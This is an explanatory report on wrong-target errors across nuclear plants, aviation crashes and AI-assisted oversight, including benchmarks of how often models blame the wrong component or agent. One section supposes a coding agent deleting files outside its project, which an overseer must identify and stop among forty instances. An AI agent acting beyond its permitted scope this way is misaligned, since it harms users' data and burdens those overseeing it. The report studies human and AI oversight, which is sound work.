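# Acting on the wrong target: human selection errors in AI-assisted operations and oversight

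## What is a wrong-target error, and where does AI enter the choice?

On 13 May 1986, staff at the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin were testing N44, one of the reactor's four duplicate power-measuring channels, when they mistakenly put the test signal into another channel, N43. The reactor shut down in response to a false indication of a power surge.

A wrong-target error is an action performed on an object other than the one that needed it. The target is the particular object that the action should affect, such as a measuring channel, a patient record, a server or one running copy of an AI model. The action itself is usually sound. The Kewaunee test signal, for example, would have done no harm on channel N44, because staff had already set that channel to its tripped state. The case appears in *Information Notice No. 87-25* (1987), a warning that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)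 sent to reactor operators after its staff had found more than 200 such errors since 1981.

Wrong-target errors also happen outside nuclear plants. In April 2023, two Union Pacific trains collided at a yard in Chico, Texas, because a crew member from a third train had set the wrong track switch after an earlier move (Trains, 2024). The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Union Pacific Railroad Train Collision* (2024), gives the railroad's damage estimate as about $4.9 million. Nuclear plants have better records of these errors because their operators must report events that breach the plant's technical specifications, but those records are incomplete. *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events* (Persinko and Ramey-Smith, 1986), a study for the NRC that drew on visits to ten sites, found further errors that the plants had not been required to report. One of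 them burned up a reactor coolant pump motor and put the operator in serious danger.

### From need to effect in five steps

Acting on the right object takes five steps: deciding which object needs the action, naming it, finding it, acting on it and confirming the effect. In real jobs the steps are hard to separate, and different people often do different steps, which is one reason errors happen.

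Deciding goes wrong when someone misreads the evidence and chooses the wrong object, as the pilots did near Kegworth, England, in 1989 when they shut down their airliner's healthy engine. The nuclear reports contain few such errors. In most of the eight sample events attached to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984), someone had already chosen the right unit or system, but the worker went to a different one. The nuclear record is therefore useful for studying the later steps but of little use for studying misdiagnosis.

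Naming means writing down the chosen target as a number. In some of the events that Persinko and Ramey-Smith studied, procedures required workers to copy or generate a list of valve or switch numbers at every use, and the workers wrote down wrong numbers. The two investigators also list a test procedure with its valve numbers reversed, and a case in which someone used Unit 1 drawings to give instructions for Unit 2. A worker who follows instructions with such errors exactly will still go to the wrong valve.

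On 14 April 1987, an operator at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland made an error at the finding step. He went to close a spray valve on Unit 1 but closed the corresponding valve on Unit 2. The harm fell on Unit 1, where about 4,000 gallons of borated water entered the containment building because the valve was still open. A wrong-target error always involves acting on an object that did not need action and failing to act on the one that did, and either can cause harm.

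A person can also be in the right place and operate the wrong control. At St. Lucie 2 in January 1986, an operator doing the weekly turbine test operated the trip lever instead of the test lever. On 29 April of the same year, a technician testing the "A" reactor trip circuits tripped the "B" breaker, and a reactor at full power shut down. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report* on that trip attributes the error to the test cabinets being side by side. The plant then required the door of the bypass breaker cabinet to stay shut during the test.

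Confirming the effect of an action only works if the person checks something that would differ had the target been wrong. Persinko and Ramey-Smith found people "verifying" a valve's position by looking at the lock on the valve. At Surry in March 1985, an operator who was supposed to disable the automatic carbon dioxide fire system in one zone disabled it in another, and nobody noticed for about ten hours. In 1984, at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, technicians who were supposed to calibrate the speed instrument of one emergency cooling system calibrated the instrument of a different cooling system instead. They discovered the error because the reading was more than 40% over the procedure's limit, and their supervisor thought this odd enough to look into.

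### Slips and misidentifications

The usual psychological account of these errors comes from Donald Norman and James Reason and depends on what the person meant to do. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as performing an action other than the one intended. He excluded errors of decision-making and problem-solving.

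One of his types, the description error, fits the present subject closely. The person has formed an appropriate intention but has specified it too loosely to single out one object, so a similar object will satisfy it. Norman's examples are domestic. Someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, or goes to measure out rice and pours cooking oil, because both stand on the counter in glass containers. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), an extract from a design textbook, has the shorthand: "The right action on the wrong object." (Collections of anecdotes like Norman's are good for sorting errors into kinds. They cannot show how often each kind happens.)

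The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 literature review, quotes Reason's definition of slips as errors in carrying out a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan behind it was good. In the complementary failure, someone carries out a bad plan perfectly.

Wrong-target errors can be slips or misidentifications. In a slip, the person intends the right target but acts on another, as the Calvert Cliffs operator did. In a misidentification, the person acts on the intended target but has wrongly judged which one needs the action, as the Kegworth pilots did. The operator who takes Unit 2's valve for Unit 1's holds a false belief, so some would call his error a mistake, but this report counts it as a slip because he knew which valve needed closing. The NRC wrote in 1984 that "misidentification of equipment" was the primary cause of most events, but it meant taking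 one piece of equipment for another, and most such errors are slips as defined here.

A slip and a misidentification can look identical from outside. According to the NRC review, an operator may press the wrong button because he has misdiagnosed the problem or because he has confused the button with another one. The two errors differ in how they can be caught. Norman argued that a person detects a slip only when some monitoring process registers a discrepancy between intention and act. For example, an operator who wanted Unit 1 rereads the tag, sees Unit 2, and stops. This works only if the tags differ, which at Turkey Point in 1983 they did not. Rereading the label doesn't help a pilot who has decided on the wrong engine, because the label matches his intention. He can catch the error only by going back to the evidence for his decision.

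The miscopied valve number doesn't fit neatly into either category. Whoever copied it made a slip, but the operator who receives the sheet inherits a misidentification. He can't catch it by checking the valve tag, because the tag matches the sheet. A comparison can only expose errors introduced after the reference was written. Checking the tag against the work order can therefore catch errors in finding the valve and acting on it, but not in the deciding and naming that produced the order.

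### An extra trip signal, or the loss of the last train

The damage from acting on the wrong target depends heavily on what else is out of service at the time. Nuclear plants have duplicates at several levels. A unit is one of several similar plants on a site. A train is one of several duplicate sets of safety equipment, such as pumps and valves. A channel is one of several duplicate measuring and signalling paths.

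Kewaunee's protection system trips the reactor, meaning that it shuts the reactor down automatically, when two of four channels call for it. The count on 13 May 1986 went like this:

| Moment | Channels calling for a trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0 of 4 | Reactor runs |
| N44 set to tripped for its test | 1 of 4 | Reactor runs |
| Test signal goes into N43 | 2 of 4 | Reactor trips |

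Setting N44 to tripped had in effect changed the rule from two of four to any one of the remaining three, so a second signal would complete the trip whether it came from human error or anything else. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-25* (1979) describes a trip that involved no wrong target. Staff at Turkey Point Unit 4 were testing channel C when a voltage spike on channel A completed a two-of-three trip. After the trip, Unit 4 lost its outside power supply because the transformer it needed was out for maintenance, and shared electrical equipment then brought down Unit 3 as well.

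Testers can also bypass a channel, so that its signal no longer counts, which makes it harder for the system to trip. With one of four channels in bypass, two of the remaining three must signal for a trip. If a tester then bypasses a second channel by mistake, both remaining channels must work, and after a third bypass the system cannot trip. Staff at one US plant put a safety channel into bypass by mistake during a test in March 1978, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1978), though one such error would not have disabled a two-of-four system.

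In August 1982, Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia was at full power while the "B" loop of a two-train cooling-water system was being taken out of service for maintenance. Workers who were supposed to close the "B" inlet valve closed the "A" valve instead. This left the plant with neither loop, and so without its means of removing heat after an accident. When one of two trains is under maintenance, the wrong train is necessarily the one the plant is relying on.

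The error at Kewaunee was apparent at once because the reactor stopped. But closing the wrong valve on a standby system may not disturb a running plant. In many of the events the NRC reviewed in 1984, staff went a long time without recognising that a safety function had been lost.

### Which copy of the model?

People who oversee AI systems also choose among duplicates, and the objects have less familiar names. Companies do not all use these names the same way, but the distinctions between the objects are real.

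A model family is a developer's line of related models under a common name, such as Claude or GPT. A checkpoint is a copy of one model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at a particular moment. A deployment is a checkpoint that someone has loaded and given instructions, tools, permissions and an address for receiving requests. A model instance is one running copy, with its own session, permissions and identifier. A session is a stretch of work, including the messages, files and results that have built up in it.

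Two instances of the same checkpoint have identical weights, so it may be impossible to tell them apart by their general behaviour. They differ in their identifiers, sessions and permissions. The term "running copy" is also imprecise, because one set of weights loaded on a server can serve many sessions at once. An overseer who switches off the server to stop one session stops them all. An overseer can therefore pick the wrong level as well as the wrong object, for instance by withdrawing a whole deployment when the fault was in the files of a single session.

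### Five roles for an AI system

Suppose a company runs forty instances of a coding agent, and instance 17 starts deleting files outside its project. Another AI system might help the overseer in any of five roles.

| Role | In the example | Steps it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing | Traces the deletions in the logs to one instance | Decide |
| Proposing the target | Recommends stopping instance 17 | Decide, name |
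| Filling in the identifier | Turns "the agent on the billing job" into the identifier in the stop command | Name |
| Executing after approval | Locates the instance and stops it once the overseer agrees | Find, act, often confirm |
| Checking a person's choice | Compares the overseer's command with the logs, or inspects the result | Name and find if before the action, confirm if after |

The table is reasoning from the steps of the job. It carries no information about how often an AI system errs in each role.

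A wrong diagnosis can lead the overseer to misidentify the target, even if they carry out every later step correctly. A wrong proposal can do the same, and because it already names a target, the overseer can more easily skip the logs. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's indication instead of searching for evidence oneself, and they have tested it in experiments with pilots and clinicians, among others.

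Filling in the identifier can introduce the same kind of error as the miscopied valve number, even though it looks like clerical work. If the overseer wants instance 17 and the command contains 71, she will catch the error by rereading the command only if she knows the right number from another source, such as the original alarm. If she first saw the number in the command, she has nothing to compare it with.

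When an AI agent executes the action, either the agent or the overseer can make the wrong-target error. If the overseer approves stopping instance 17 and the agent stops 71, the error is the agent's. If she approves 71 by mistake and the agent stops it, the error is hers, even if an AI proposal led her to it. "Slip" and "misidentification" describe people's intentions. For an agent, we can observe whether the object in its command matches the object in the approved plan. Machine execution also separates the overseer from the object, so she learns the effect only from what the system reports. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automation in high-risk industry was inadequate feedback rather than automation itself. This is more an argument than a finding, and he made it long before AI agents, but it applies directly to a stop command that returns "done"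 without naming what it stopped.

An AI checker has the same limits as a human one. If it sees only the overseer's instruction and the command, it can catch 17 mistyped as 71. To catch an overseer who has blamed the wrong instance, it needs the deletion logs and must use them to work out which instance was responsible before it looks at her answer.

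## Why do operators act on the wrong unit, train or engine?

On 14 April 1983, an operator at the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida set out with two tags to close two steam valves. Five days later, the same operator reported that two different valves were closed. Unit 3 had apparently been running at full power all that time without its backup supply of cooling water. After this event, the NRC began collecting wrong-target errors from across the industry. Its findings come from event reports and later interviews, and airline accident investigators have worked in much the same way. No AI system was advising the people who made the errors described here.

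### Turkey Point: the wrong valves closed for five days

Turkey Point's two reactors shared three pumps, A, B and C, for auxiliary feedwater, which carries heat away from a reactor if the main water supply fails. Steam drives the pumps, so a pump cannot run if its steam valve is closed. In April 1983 Unit 4 was down for refuelling and repairs, and pump A was out of service. Unit 3 therefore relied on pumps B and C, and on the two valves that fed them steam, 3-084A and 3-086B.

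Workers were also adding a second steam line to each pump. The new lines had their own valves, which had to stay closed during the work. On 11 April the plant gave permission to open two of them, 001B and 001C, for a pressure test. On 14 April the operator was assigned to close them again and hang a warning tag on each. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, issued that August, describes what staff found on 19 April.

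| Valve | Position it should have been in | What staff found on 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| 001B, new line to pump B | Closed, with a tag | Closed, tag missing |
| 001C, new line to pump C | Closed, with a tag | Open, tag missing |
| 3-084A, working line to pump B | Open | Closed, carrying the tag for 001B |
| 3-086B, working line to pump C | Open | Closed, carrying the tag for 001C |

The tags were meant for 001B and 001C, but their text also mentioned 3-084A and 3-086B. An operator could compare the tag with the valve in front of him, find a match, and still be at the wrong valve. This resembles Norman's description error, except that the loose description was written on the tag. The error looks like a slip, since the operator's orders were to close the new valves, but the naming made it more likely.

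The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) gives a slightly different account of the job, in which the operator was to verify that the new valves were shut and then hang the tags. If that account is right, he expected closed valves and found open ones, which might have made him wonder whether he was in the right place.

Nobody can be certain what the operator did. The plant's procedure required a second person to check the retagging independently, but nobody did. The company concluded that the operator had closed the wrong valves on 14 April, and the regulator assumed the same. In the NRC's *Proposed Civil Penalty* (1983), the regional administrator wrote that the fine could have been $320,000, at $64,000 a day for five days, but he proposed $100,000 because it was unclear how long the valves had been closed.

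Staff also checked the auxiliary feedwater system twice per shift but missed the closed valves. A draft NRC account called it "virtually impossible" to mistake the valves for others, but named personnel error as the major cause. In *Proposed Abnormal Occurrence*, Denton (1983), who headed the NRC office that regulated reactors, objected that the two statements were inconsistent. He wanted the account to mention that the company had considered and ruled out deliberate tampering.

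Persinko and Ramey-Smith later gave a more ordinary explanation for the failed checks. An operator had looked at the locks on the valves instead of the valves' positions, and a lock can hold a valve either open or shut. They also noted overtime, with seven eight-hour days and nine twelve-hour days worked without a day off.

The plant had another wrong-target error less than six months later. On 2 October 1983 an operator was supposed to lock two containment spray valves closed on Unit 3, which was shutting down, but instead locked the matching valves closed on Unit 4, which was at power. The NRC found that the same keys opened both units' locks and that the valves had identical tags. The operator had also left the job sheet behind. A replacement operator later found the Unit 3 valves open and closed them, but didn't realise that his predecessor must have closed other valves instead. The Unit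 4 valves stayed closed for more than 28 hours, until a routine monthly test.

### Counting the errors

The NRC's office for analysing operating data went looking for events like the one in April 1983. It found 26 more from January 1981 to about August 1983. According to a summary of that study, *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train* (1984), 19 of the 27 events came from human error during maintenance and testing, and 16 of those 19 happened near full power. (Persinko and Ramey-Smith repeat the figure as 19 of 27 resulting from "human error", which wrongly suggests that the other eight had some other cause.)

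*Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train* (Heltemes, 1984) added 13 events from the following year to the list. *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit / Wrong Train / Wrong Component* (Black, 1987) added 28 to an earlier total of 220, bringing the count for 1981 to 1986 to 248.

The first study counted only events in which a safety system lost its function, while the later lists also included errors on single components, so the jump from 27 to 248 doesn't mean that operators were getting worse. Black's update switched to counting events per plant per year, which is a fairer way to look for a trend. The NRC reported in 1987 that this rate had not changed substantially and seemed to be higher at plants with little operating experience. The United States had between 75 and 100 working reactors in those years, so 248 reports is very roughly one per reactor every two years.

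That figure can't be turned into a chance of error per action, because nobody counted the thousands of times operators went to the right valve.

### What the NRC found at ten sites

Persinko and Ramey-Smith wanted to find the causes of the errors as well as count them. Their team visited ten sites, chosen from the event reports to cover a range of reactor makers, ages and sizes. At each site they followed a common interview guide, spoke where possible to the person who had made the error, walked through the plant and took photographs. They discussed no events at one site, Oconee. The team then used professional judgement to identify one primary contributor to each of 35 events, and any secondary ones.

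| Contributor | Events in which it played a part | Events in which it was primary |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 19 (54%) | 11 |
| Training or inexperience | 15 (43%) | 5 |
| Procedures | 13 (37%) | 5 |
| Physical stress, including fatigue and heat | 9 (26%) | 1 |
| Communications | 6 (17%) | 3 |
| Mind set | 6 (17%) | 4 |
| Layout or equipment design | 6 (17%) | 4 |
| Being rushed | 4 (11%) | 0 |
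| Drawings | 2 (6%) | 1 |
| Interruption of work | 2 (6%) | 1 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because most events had several contributors. Only eight of the 35 had just one known contributor. Physical stress was seldom the main problem, but it was a secondary factor in eight events, and the investigators concluded that it makes other weaknesses more likely to lead to an error. They used "mind set" to mean a fixed expectation, such as assuming that the next job will be like the last.

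I would not lean hard on the exact percentages, and neither should anyone designing a plant around them.

 

The team had no comparison group. If poor labels were common throughout these plants, they would also have been present at many jobs that went well, and finding them in 54% of the errors would be weak evidence of how much harm they do. Thirty-five events is a small sample, and a different team might have ranked the contributors differently. Operations staff made 24 of the 32 errors for which the investigators knew the person's job, but they may also do most of the work in which such errors are possible.

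The team's walks through the plants gave some support to the finding about labels. Parts of the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan were labelled with duct tape and marker pen. One event at LaSalle in Illinois involved labels that staff never used because they did not trust them. Some plants were by then installing coded tags and colour schemes.

Even a good label may differ from its neighbour by a single character. Heltemes lists two selection errors from 1983. In August, an electrician at Surry who was supposed to work on valve MOV-2289B, on Unit 2, disabled MOV-1289B, on Unit 1. In December, an operator at Calvert Cliffs who was told to disconnect the number 13 service water pump disconnected the number 13 saltwater pump, which was running.

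### Errors in front of a correct label

The French nuclear industry had the same problem, and labeling does not easily explain one of its cases. On Easter Sunday 1984, the Bugey plant called in a technician who was on standby at home. Unit 3 was starting up, and he had to simulate a safety signal on one of its valves, 3 ANG 31 VL. In the relay room, he simulated it on 2 ANG 31 VL instead, and Unit 2, which was at full power, shut down.

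The French report, which Heltemes circulated with his memo, found the marking adequate. The technician had read the correct valve and unit numbers on his instruction sheet, and a label in front of him showed that the equipment belonged to Unit 2. He had to walk through Unit 2's electrical rooms to reach Unit 3's, and he stopped too early. The investigators thought the layout might have played a part, but considered a moment of inattention more likely. They wrote that paint and bigger signs would make a repeat less likely but would not rule it out.

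A similar error occurred at Zion, Illinois, in January 1984. After a test, an equipment operator had to disconnect two bypass breakers, first train A's and then train B's. He disconnected the first correctly, but instead of moving on to train B's bypass breaker, he disconnected train A's main trip breaker, and the reactor shut down. The company reported that the breakers were clearly marked, the room was well lit and the operator knew the steps.

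Three days later, at Turkey Point, an operator closed a bypass breaker at one rack and should then have walked to another rack to trip the "B" breaker. Instead, he stayed where he was and tripped "A". As at Bugey, the person was standing at equipment that looked right for the next step, and nothing forced him to move on.

At Dresden, Illinois, in July 1984, an operator sent alone to open a bypass valve for Unit 3 opened Unit 2's instead, even though the floor areas were yellow for Unit 2 and blue for Unit 3. He had only a few days' experience, most of his training had been on Unit 2, and the two systems were mirror images.

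These cases show that a label works only if the person reads it to check that they have the right unit. Someone who already feels sure of being in the right place has little reason to check.

### How procedures send people to the wrong place

Persinko and Ramey-Smith found three main ways in which procedures led to errors. One was the use of a single procedure for several units, trains or plant conditions. The reader has to pick out the right column or paragraph at every step, and people often picked the wrong one by accident. At McGuire in North Carolina, one procedure covered eight inverters (devices that supply power to instruments) across both units, and it confused the person doing the work and the second person checking it.

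Plants often responded by splitting the shared procedure involved in the event into separate ones. When the investigators asked whether the plant had split its other shared procedures too, the answer was usually no.

Other procedures were hard to follow. Some were long or complicated, or made the reader flip back and forth. Some left out details or warnings, or printed diagrams of both trains on one page. The third problem was the hand-copied valve and switch numbers described earlier.

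An instruction can also be wrong before it reaches the worker. At the Trojan plant in Oregon in September 1983, a maintenance order correctly called for cutting power to the train A pump but mistakenly called for closing off the train B pump. Staff hung the tags as ordered. About three hours later, the maintenance worker found the mistake while checking the tags before starting work on the A pump.

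At Three Mile Island Unit 2 that December, a control room operator ordered the wrong filter train back into service. The operator carrying out the order then operated a different damper from the one it named. In this report's terms, the first error was a misidentification and the second was a slip.

### Blaming the person

Many of the people Persinko and Ramey-Smith interviewed thought that these errors just happen and that little can prevent them. In the vast majority of events, the plant responded by disciplining or counseling whoever was involved. At Zion, for example, the company explained that it could find nothing lacking in the training, the procedure or the operating experience, so it took disciplinary action.

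By contrast, *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train*, the earlier study of 27 events, found that most plants responded with better procedures, better identification or both. The two studies covered different events and used different sources. The first relied on reports, while the second team could ask staff what had happened. A plant can also combine discipline with better identification or procedures. After the 1982 Hatch error, managers reprimanded staff and changed the tags and locks.

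Heltemes's 13 events fall somewhere between the two. Counselling is listed as a response in eight of them, and as the only response in seven of those. This affects the evidence, because a plant that stops investigating once it has identified who made the error has no reason to record that the label was unreadable. Persinko and Ramey-Smith found that the official event reports usually left out some of the contributing factors.

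The NRC closed the matter in 1988 without new requirements. According to its *Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train*, the agency did so because it was already covering the problem in broader inspections and the industry's own institute was reviewing what plants did about it.

### Kegworth: the vibration stopped

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shook, and smoke and fumes entered the cockpit. The following account is from the 1990 report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

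The left engine's readings fluctuated and its vibration gauge went to the top of the scale, while the right engine's readings stayed steady. The captain looked at the instruments but later said they had given him no clear indication of the source of the trouble. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which he associated with the right engine because of what he knew about the aircraft's air supply.

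The captain asked the first officer which engine it was. The first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." The captain told him to throttle it back.

The shuddering stopped almost at once, which the investigators put down to coincidence. The crew had switched off the autothrottle, which had been feeding the damaged left engine more fuel to hold its speed, and with less fuel the engine stopped surging. The pilots thought they had found the faulty engine, and they went on to shut down the right-hand one.

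For most of the descent, nothing convinced the pilots that they had shut down the wrong engine. The left engine was running at reduced power, and its gauge still showed heavy vibration, but the gauge was small and pilots had learned from older aircraft not to put much trust in such instruments. The captain began to review what had happened, but radio traffic interrupted him. Passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames from the left engine, but none of them told the pilots, even after the captain announced that he had shut down the right one.

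When the crew added power on the final approach, the left engine failed. The aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway near Kegworth, short of the runway, and 47 people died.

The captain misidentified the damaged engine when he acted on the first officer's answer. The first officer's broken-off word leaves open the possibility that he had seen the correct engine and then named the other. He could not later remember what he had seen on the instruments, so nobody can settle whether he did.

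### TransAsia 235: the wrong throttle

TransAsia Flight 235, an ATR 72-600 turboprop, took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015. At a little over 1,000 feet, a fault in the automatic system for the right engine turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind, so they produced almost no thrust. The cockpit display warned of a flameout on engine 2, the right engine. Engine 1 was working normally, and the automatic system increased its power to compensate.

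Within seconds the captain, who was flying, said he would pull back the throttle of engine 1. The first officer asked him to wait and cross-check. According to the 2016 report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, the crew did not carry out the documented procedure for identifying the failed engine. The captain reduced power on engine 1 and shut it down about 45 seconds after the warning, leaving the aircraft with no useful thrust from either engine.

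As stall warnings sounded, the crew realised they had lost both engines and tried to restart engine 1. Shortly before the crash, the captain said he had pulled back the wrong throttle. Engine 1 was restarting, but too late. The aircraft clipped a road viaduct and fell into the Keelung River. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died.

The captain's error was probably both a slip and a mistaken belief. He hastily chose the wrong word or the wrong engine, and that choice became a belief. His last remark sounds as if he had just realized that he had meant engine 2 all along and moved the wrong lever. But he had named engine 1 aloud at the start and went on to shut it down in a separate action, which is easier to explain if he believed that engine 1 had failed.

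When the captain first pulled back the throttle on engine 1, its power readings fell, which also made the mistake harder to notice. The display now showed two weak engines instead of one, so someone who checked only whether engine 1 looked weak would have found that it did. The warning still identified engine 2, but by then the crew was also dealing with an aircraft close to stalling.

### Jeju Air 2216: an open question

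Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, hit birds on its approach to Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024. It landed on its belly, ran off the runway and struck a concrete structure that held landing antennas. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. A preliminary report in January 2025 confirmed that both engines contained bird remains. It also reported that both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, which makes it much harder to work out what the pilots knew.

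In July 2025, while the investigation was still open, Reuters reported that investigators had evidence that the pilots had shut down the left engine, although the right one had suffered more damage. Relatives of the victims objected to the way the investigators had presented this, and the pilots' union objected to the emphasis on the crew. Even if this interim finding holds, knowing which engine stopped isn't enough to classify the error. Both engines had taken in birds, so there may have been no healthy engine to choose, and the crew may have judged the left one to be worse or reached for the wrong control.

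### What plants and cockpits have in common

In both settings, designers duplicate equipment for safety and make the duplicates alike, because identical trains are easier to maintain and identical engines are easier to fly. Operators therefore have only a small feature to tell them apart by, such as the first digit of a valve number or the side of an instrument panel.

People also carry over expectations from earlier experience. The Dresden operator had learned his job mostly on Unit 2 and went to Unit 2. The Kegworth captain reasoned from what he knew about air supply, and he distrusted vibration gauges. Such knowledge is usually helpful, which is why people rely on it when they are busy.

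Operators also act on the wrong unit because they rely on a sign that seems to confirm their choice but would have been there anyway. The locks at Turkey Point were on the valves whether the valves were open or closed. The shuddering at Kegworth stopped because of a change to the damaged engine's fuel supply. On TransAsia 235, the captain's own action produced the reading that made engine 1 look weak. In each case the person could have checked something that distinguished the right target from the wrong one: the valve's position, the left engine's vibration gauge, or the number in the warning.

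Interruptions and haste occur in both settings, but they matter more in aviation. Haste was not the main contributor to any of the 35 nuclear events, whereas the TransAsia captain had committed himself within seconds. At the Blayais plant in France, in April 1984, a shift supervisor and his assistant were locking out equipment on Unit 1 at about four in the morning when a call took the supervisor back to the control room. An operator then locked out equipment on Unit 2, which was running, and the reactor shut down. At Kegworth, a radio message interrupted the captain as he tried to review the evidence, and he never resumed the review.

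## How often do AI systems name the wrong component or agent?

An AI system advising the Kegworth crew would have had to name one engine from the evidence. Language models are often wrong when researchers give them similar tasks in software. In tests published in 2026, the better methods named the wrong agent in roughly 15% to 50% of failed runs. When asked to identify faulty software components, the leading systems got something wrong in between a quarter and two thirds of cases. An operator who accepted every suggestion would make the same errors at the same rate. These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, and cover only the AI's errors, before any person has acted.

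### Finding the faulty component

When an online service fails, engineers try to find out which part failed first, when and why. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market into test questions. Each question gives a half-hour window and asks for the component, the start time, the reason or some combination of these. The model can search the system's performance figures, logs and traces (records of which component called which). The prompt lists every possible component and reason. An answer scores a point only if every requested element is right.

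When the OpenRCA benchmark launched, the best system scored 11.34%. It was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using software that let it write and run code to search the data. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists only Claude Opus 4.6 on its *OpenRCA* page, at 34.9%. If that figure is right, about two in three of its answers were still at least partly wrong.

An AI system can name the right component but the wrong cause. In one bank case, the system tested at launch correctly named the server Tomcat01 but blamed lost data packets, when the true reason was network delay. The answer was scored as correct because the question asked only for the component. An operator who followed it would have gone to the right server but might have applied the wrong fix. At launch, no model correctly answered any question that asked for all three elements (component, time and reason). The best score on questions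 about a single element was 16.78%, but that figure combines questions about components, times and reasons.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) scores models only on identifying the components at fault. Its 59 tasks are incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The model explores a snapshot of alerts, logs, traces and service connections, then submits its list. If the list omits any component at fault, it scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of listed components that are at fault, so a list with one right component and one wrong one scores 50%.

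Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch in May 2026 with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. Opus 4.7 could have reached 47% by answering about half the tasks perfectly, or by naming the faulty component nearly every time along with one that wasn't at fault, so it didn't necessarily miss the faulty component 53% of the time.

Longer investigations did not help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms, or the tool the testers had used to cause the fault, to their lists of causes. That tool did cause the fault, but most live incidents don't involve one.

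*SREGym* (2026) tests agents on a running system instead of a snapshot. Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases, depending on the agent software and model.

### Finding the agent that caused the failure

The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which one agent might search the web and another write code. A model reads the transcript and names the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. An answer is correct if it matches the human annotators' label. *AgenTracer*, an early attempt to train a model for this task, reported that the reasoning models then available were generally less than 10% accurate.

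Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models directly which agent was at fault. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the shorter runs and 82% of the longer ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on the longer runs would be a single run. Some of the score is also easy to get, since even the tiny Qwen 0.5B named the right agent in 41% of the shorter runs.

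Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, used a model to map which earlier results each step drew on, then traced the failure back through the map. With GLM-5.2, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 runs, compared with 62.5% when the same model read the whole transcript at once.

Two later benchmarks differ in where their failures come from. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the same data, the builders kept a run only if the injected error turned success into failure, so they knew exactly which step to blame. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *LongRCA Bench* from 1,140 naturally occurring failures, in runs averaging 156 steps. Their method, RCTA, gathers suspicious steps and then checks whether the error was already present in the instructions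 the agent had received.

| Test | Method and model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter runs | Direct question, Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, longer runs | Direct question, Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs (89 for the agent score) | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
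| LongRCA Bench, 200-run sample | RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |

The 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points better than a guess made without reading the transcripts. Someone who always blamed the most common culprit in each of the benchmark's five sources would be right 40.3% of the time.

In every row, the model identifies the faulty agent more often than the step where the error occurred. It identifies the kind of error least often. On Who&When Pro, DeFA with GLM-5.2 classified the error correctly in only 41% of runs. An overseer needs to know only which agent is faulty to stop it, but also needs the right step to restore the work to its state before the error.

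### Why a model picks the wrong object

Models have trouble with duplicates, as the operators at Turkey Point did. The bank in OpenRCA has servers named Tomcat01 through Tomcat04. Traversal's blog post *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* describes cases where the data give no principled reason to choose between two near-identical components, IG01 and IG02. Traversal sells incident-investigation software, so it has reasons to play down a public benchmark, but anyone can check its complaint because the data are public.

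Faults also spread between components. If a payment service relies on a database, a database fault can bring down the payment service too, and the payment service may produce more of the alarms. Errors spread between agents in the same way. In one Who&When run, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16 another agent, Assistant, left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and at step 19 the team gave the wrong total. Assistant was at fault, even though the data came from WebSurfer and the error is visible at step 19.

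LongRCA Bench attributes an error to the instruction if the instruction already contained it and the receiving agent simply carried it out. A worker who follows a miscopied valve number is in the same position as that agent. In these cases, a model that blames the agent that did the visible damage will name the wrong one.

Early errors can be particularly hard to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) divided runs into thirds. In runs from a system called Magentic-One, models identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. But accuracy stayed fairly level in the other two systems tested.

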